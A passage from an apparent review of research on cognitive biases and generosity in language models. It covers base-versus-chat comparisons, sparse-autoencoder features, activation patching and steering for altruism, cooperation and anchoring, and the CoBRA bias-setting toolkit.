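| 60% | 65% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 95% |

The chat model's predictions have a correlation of 1.0 with people's choices, compared with 0.5 for the base model, so the chat model would win by Shapira and colleagues' measure. But it exaggerates the differences, and its loss rises sharply whenever someone makes a choice to which it gave a low probability. Its average loss is 0.85, compared with 0.66 for the base model, so it would lose by Binz and colleagues' measure. Such overconfidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because post-trained models were also less accurate.

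The amount of history in the prompt also differs. Shapira and colleagues presented every one-shot game or lottery on its own. A transcript in Psych-201 covers a participant's whole session, so by the tenth lottery a model has seen nine of that person's earlier choices. Base models may be better at picking up a person's habits, just as they overtook the chat models after the first round of bargaining. This would fit both sets of results. A researcher could test this by scoring the same one-shot games with both measures, with and without the participant's earlier choices in the prompt.

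Neither study measures a model's own biases, and lower fit can mean that a model shows a bias either more or less strongly than people do. A chat model with an exaggerated preference for inaction predicts people badly, and so does one that never makes people's intuitive errors. So Binz and colleagues' result does not contradict *Instructed to Bias*, which found that tuning strengthened known human biases. A tuned model can show a human bias more strongly than its base model and still be worse at predicting what a particular person will choose.

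### The missing evidence on favours and gifts

For the four biases that CogMir measured with survey questions, and for prosocial choice, these studies leave large gaps:

| Tendency | Evidence on its origin |
|---|---|
| Ben Franklin effect | None |
| Gambler's fallacy | None |
| Confirmation bias | Cross-tuned models, with average scores near zero |
| Halo effect | Cross-tuned models, with scores that depend on both the base model and the instruction data |
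| Giving and cooperating | Predictions of people's choices, but not the models' own choices |

Even for the halo effect, the cross-tuning results do not include the base models' scores before tuning. Claims that models acquire a Ben Franklin effect from human text, or that preference training makes them generous, are therefore guesses.

A tester could start with a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers release a copy from each stage of training. The question about lending Sam a pen would need some changes so that the base model can answer it. It should be a plain text that ends just before the rating, preceded by a few completed ratings on unrelated subjects. A scale from 1 to 9 is better than one from 1 to 11, because many models write "10" and "11" by starting with "1". The tester can then calculate an average rating for every copy in the same way, from the probabilities of the nine digits:

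mean rating = Σ r × p(r) / Σ p(r)

A copy that puts less than, say, 80% of its probability on the digits is not following the answer format, so it should not count as unbiased. If the difference between the pen-lending and control conditions first appears after preference training, that stage is the most likely source of the bias.

Confirming the suspicion would take cross-tuning with preference data. *From Fallback to Frontline* also calls for experiments that keep pretraining fixed and vary the post-training recipe. The tester would train each of two base models separately on two sets of comparisons, using several seeds for each combination. Raters chose the warmer reply in one set and only the more accurate reply in the other. If the Ben Franklin score is about 0.15 in both models after training on the first set and 0.02 after the second, the effect depends on the preference data. If the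 score is 0.15 in one model and 0.02 in the other regardless of the set, the effect depends on the base model. The dictator game could be tested the same way, using the share given away instead of the rating.

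## Finding and changing a tendency inside the model

Cross-tuning can show which part of training a tendency depends on, but not how the trained model arrives at a particular answer. In the basic dictator game, a model that gives away $50 out of $100 might be weighing the other player's interests, applying a rule about fair shares, or writing the number that most often follows a request to divide $100. A tester can try other prompts to distinguish these explanations, but a new prompt usually changes several things at once.

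Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a prompt. With an open-weight model, they can change some of these activations without changing the prompt. If the model then gives less, those activations affect how much it gives.

### A generous prompt and a selfish one

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* uses this approach on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model divides $100 with another player and must answer with a whole number. The researchers take the ten most likely next tokens, keep those that are valid amounts, and average those amounts, weighted by probability, instead of collecting many answers. If "50" has a probability of 0.6, "40" has 0.2 and the other tokens are not amounts, the average gift is (0.6 × 50 + 0.2 × 40)/0.8, or $47.50.

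Two prompts differ only in whether they call the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave 49.1% with the first, 22.1% with the second and 46.4% with neither word. Adding "generous" therefore changed very little, and most of the difference between the two prompts comes from "selfish".

To see what differs inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features, chosen from a very large set. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, and it often corresponds to a recognisable idea. The search went as follows:

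1. At each layer, the researchers subtracted the activations for the selfish prompt from those for the generous prompt, which gives a difference vector δ.
2. They scored each feature by how far δ points in the feature's direction d, using the product δ · d. In two dimensions, if δ is (3, 4), a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) scores 5 and one with direction (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.
3. They repeated this with eight variations, such as a pot of $20 or the words "prosocial" and "egoistic".
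4. They kept the features that scored strongly, and with the same sign, in all nine pairs of prompts, and selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores. That is 0.024% of all the features.

They then checked when these features were active in other tasks. They put 328 features in a "reasoning" group because these were relatively more active on multi-step problems, and 327 in a "quick judgement" group because these were relatively more active on tasks such as recognising a stereotype or the mood of a sentence. The other 1,393 fitted neither group.

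### Changing the features

In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt but overwrite selected features with their values from another. When they ran the generous prompt with the reasoning features set to their values from the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points, which is 38% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Overwriting the quick-judgement features lowered giving by 1.0 point, and overwriting an equally large random selection of the unclassified features lowered it by 0.6.

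Patching both classified groups together had nearly the same effect as patching all 2,048 features, while patching the other 1,393 had little effect. Those 1,393 features had also differed reliably between the generous and selfish prompts. A feature can therefore consistently accompany selfish answers without doing much to cause them, which is why the experiment needs its second step.

Patching needs a matching prompt to copy values from. Steering does not. The researchers combined the differences in the 655 classified features into one vector f for each layer and added it to the layer's activations h while the model answered the neutral prompt:

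h′ = h + αf

Positive values of α moved the gifts towards an equal split, and negative values moved them towards zero.

The same vectors also changed the model's choices in other games. In the trust game, where the experimenters triple what the model sends to a partner, the model sent 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% with α = 1 and 2.8% with α = −1. Positive steering also raised contributions in a public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game. It had almost no effect on three reflection problems, including the bat-and-ball problem, so it does not simply raise every number the model gives.

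### Generosity, fairness or the number 50

In the ultimatum game, positive steering raised the lowest offer the model said it would accept. This does not look like generosity, because a more generous player should be willing to accept less. The increase fits a concern for fairness, or simply a tendency to choose amounts closer to half.

The researchers looked at which words each feature makes more likely and counted "split", "half" and "50" as signs of fairness and "zero" and "0" as signs of self-interest. Some of these features may do little more than promote a particular number. Results on the reflection problems cannot rule this out, because the answers to those problems are 1, 5 and 7, and a slight push towards 50 would hardly affect them.

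Two of the study's other games could help. In one, the partner receives a quarter of what the model gives up, and in the other, four times as much. Equal payoffs then require different gifts:

| Partner receives | Gift that makes payoffs equal | Both players end with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 × the gift | $80 | $20 |
| 4 × the gift | $20 | $80 |

If positive steering moves the gifts towards $80 and $20, the vector represents something like fairness, but if it moves both towards $50, the vector represents a number. A tester could also ask the model to divide $100 between two of its own savings accounts, where generosity would not explain a move towards an even split.

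Features linked to emotional words had little effect on how much Llama gave. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), however, inducing sadness made reasoning models give more in dictator games with $5 to $15, as expected in people. Results for models without reasoning were mixed, so the role of emotion may depend on the model.

### Cooperation that depends on two words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had each of four chat models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

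| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Does not name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Calls the actions "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

In every version of the prisoner's dilemma that called one of the actions "Cooperate", including one with rescaled payoffs, the three larger models cooperated in 89–100% of rounds on average. With neutral labels, they cooperated about half the time or less. In six other dilemmas with neutral labels and random payoffs, they cooperated in 0–39% of rounds. High cooperation in a standard prisoner's dilemma may therefore be due more to the word "Cooperate" than to the payoffs.

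The researchers traced the decision inside Llama 3 8B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show what the model would answer if it stopped there. Up to layer 23 of 31, "Defect" was the more likely answer. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% at layer 30 and fell to 39% at the last layer. The late rise disappeared when the options were labeled "Circle" and "Square" instead.

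The researchers could also control the choice through one direction at layer 22. By fixing how far the activations pointed in that direction, they moved the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%, and the model still wrote fluent text. But when they searched again with new prompts, they found a different direction, and fixing the activations along it never raised the probability above 51%. The first direction clearly affects the choice, but the search method does not reliably find it.

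Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also describe two earlier steering studies. In one, steering a model along directions for demographic traits changed how much it gave in the dictator game. In the other, steering along a direction for altruism increased prosocial choices in six games, and steering towards altruism worked better than steering away from it.

### Setting a bias to a chosen level

CoBRA, a toolkit by CogMir's first author, Liu, and colleagues, lets researchers set the strength of an agent's bias as a number. Researchers who simulate societies with language models usually describe each agent in words, for example as an economist who loves to help people. In a pilot test with four models, such descriptions changed the framing effect differently from one model to the next. With CoBRA, a user can ask for a framing effect of, say, 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. The program measures the agent's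 bias, adjusts the agent and repeats until it reaches the target.

The measure comes from two classic experiments for each of four biases. Every question has five possible answers, worth 4 points for the most biased and 0 for the least. If a model chooses them with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, its score is

4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.05 = 2.95

CoBRA averages these scores over all versions of the question. The scores have no control condition. In one authority test, the model rates its agreement with an expert's claim, such as "Cryptocurrencies are a scam". A model that already agreed with the claim would look deferential.

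CoBRA can change the agent in three ways. It can tell the model to pretend that it has a bias "at level 40%", in steps of 5%. It can add a direction to the activations, either at a constant strength or more strongly where the context already points that way or the opposite way. Or it can fine-tune one copy of the model on biased answers and another on unbiased ones, and add the difference between their parameters to the original model. These are the average results for four open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

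| Method | Range of scores reached | Average change per step | Correlation between setting and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a percentage | 2.57 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Direction added at constant strength | 2.10 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Direction added according to context | 1.84 | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.86 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that turning the setting up always raised the bias. Prompts cover the widest range but in the largest jumps, while changes to the activations are more gradual. The methods worked best on the framing effect and worst on Wason's card task, a test of confirmation bias in which the model chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. On the card task, the context-dependent method had an average correlation of 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.94 across the models, so a higher setting tended to lower the bias in at least one model.

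When a model is available only through an API, users can change only the prompt. On the authority tests, the correlation was 1.00 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.98 for GPT-4o mini, 0.94 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.87 for Mistral Nemo.

Settings also carried over between experiments. Liu and colleagues adjusted the framing effect with questions about insurance, then tested the agents on the disease problem. For all ten characters, stronger settings still produced stronger effects, with rank correlations above 0.96. But a rank correlation measures only the order of the effects, not whether their sizes match the settings. It would be perfect even if agents set to 1, 2 and 3 scored 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 on the disease problem.

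CoBRA has not been used to set a prosocial choice, although the paper lists the Ben Franklin effect and the halo effect as possible additions. CoBRA also does not explain why a model is biased. It finds its directions by comparing a model told to "pretend" it has a bias with one told to pretend it does not, so a direction may represent playing a biased character. Liu and colleagues note that a higher authority score could come from the model deferring to instructions or accepting a role.

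### What a change inside the model can prove

*CogBias* shows how easily an experimenter can mistake some other difference between prompts for a bias. The researchers first trained a simple classifier to distinguish activations from biased prompts and control prompts, which it did with more than 99% accuracy. But only the control prompts contained advice to think carefully, and the classifier had learned to detect that advice. The researchers then included similar advice in both sets of prompts, encouraging a mental shortcut in one and discouraging it in the other.

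Steering with the resulting directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26–32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Random directions also reduced it, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions found for one family of biases worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the model in general. Steering against judgement biases such as anchoring also lowered Qwen's scores on tests of ordinary abilities by 19 percentage points. Experimenters should always compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length and check what else it changes.

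The altruism study passes a test of this kind for patching, since randomly selected features had little effect. It shows that the selected features can change how much Llama gives, but not that they are the reason Llama gives 46.4% when the prompt asks for neither generosity nor selfishness. An experimenter could test that by switching the features off under the neutral prompt. If the model still gave about 46%, something other than those features would have to explain its usual generosity.

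A feature that passed this test could still have come from any stage of training. A feature for fair division might have come from pretraining, because people write a lot about sharing, or from preference training that rewarded fair answers, and the finished model would look the same in either case.

### The same search in base and chat models

Repeating the analysis on a base model and its chat version can help separate these possibilities. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did this for anchoring in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models answered 100 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence that mentioned a slot machine and an irrelevant number. In the control prompts, a string of Xs replaced the number. The table shows how far the number moved the average answer, as a percentage of the range of options.

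| Model | Low number | High number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | −11.2 | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | −14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −3.5 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | −6.3 | +2.3 |

Both base models already showed the bias, and it was stronger after post-training in three of the four comparisons. Owusu and colleagues then ranked the connections between the models' components by how much they contributed to the bias. The top 5% of connections in the base and chat versions overlapped by about 65%, whereas two random selections of that size would overlap by about 5%.

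The shared connections were not always equally important in both versions. For low numbers in the base Qwen model, its own top 5% of connections accounted for 92% of the anchor's effect, but the chat version's top 5% accounted for only 29%. Post-training seems to have kept much of the pathway but changed which parts matter most.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked throughout Olmo 3's training for directions that make the model evil, sycophantic, impolite or humorous, by comparing text about a character who has the trait with text about one who has the opposite trait. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions from early in pretraining could still bring out the traits in the finished chat model, though they pointed only roughly the same way as later ones (cosine similarity of about 0.3).

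Steering towards evil or sycophancy lost much of its effect after preference training, while instruction tuning had reduced only impoliteness. This suggests that pretraining creates the directions and later stages change how readily the model expresses them. Results were similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, though post-training suppressed most of the traits less. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not study generosity.

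A direction can exist in a base model without affecting that model's behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) examined backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another. A direction taken from the base model triggered backtracking when added to the reasoning model, but not when added to the base model. Pretraining had created the direction, and later training connected it to backtracking.

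The closest result for a prosocial choice comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who also compared Llama with its base model. They report that the late rise towards "Cooperate" already exists in the base model and that instruction tuning modifies it. The chat version of Llama 3 8B usually defects in the named game, so this result traces the origin of an internal pull towards a word rather than of a habit of cooperating.

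### Tracing the origin of a gift

None of these comparisons covers giving. A researcher could extend the altruism study to the Llama 3.1 8B base model with a text that both versions can continue, such as "Alex is generous. Alex has $100 to divide with another player and gives away $". The researcher would replace "generous" with "selfish" to find a direction in the base model, then remove both words from the text and add that direction to each model as it completes the text.

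| Effect on giving in the base model | Effect on giving in the chat model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pretraining created the mechanism and post-training kept it |
| No | Yes | Pretraining created the direction and post-training connected it to giving |
| Yes | No | Post-training replaced or disconnected the mechanism |
| No | No | Post-training created the mechanism, or the search in the base model failed |

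This would show where the mechanism came from, but not why one version gives more than the other. To find out why, the researcher could copy the base model's values for the relevant features into the chat model. Suppose the base model gives 30% and the chat model 46%, and copying the values lowers the chat model's gift to 32%. The features would then account for 14 of the 16 percentage points that post-training added.

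A researcher could make a finer comparison using the copies of Olmo 3 from each stage of training. If the gift rose from 31% after instruction tuning to 45% after preference training, and copying the features' earlier values into the later copy reversed most of that rise, the researcher would have evidence of which stage raised the gift and which part of the model that stage changed.
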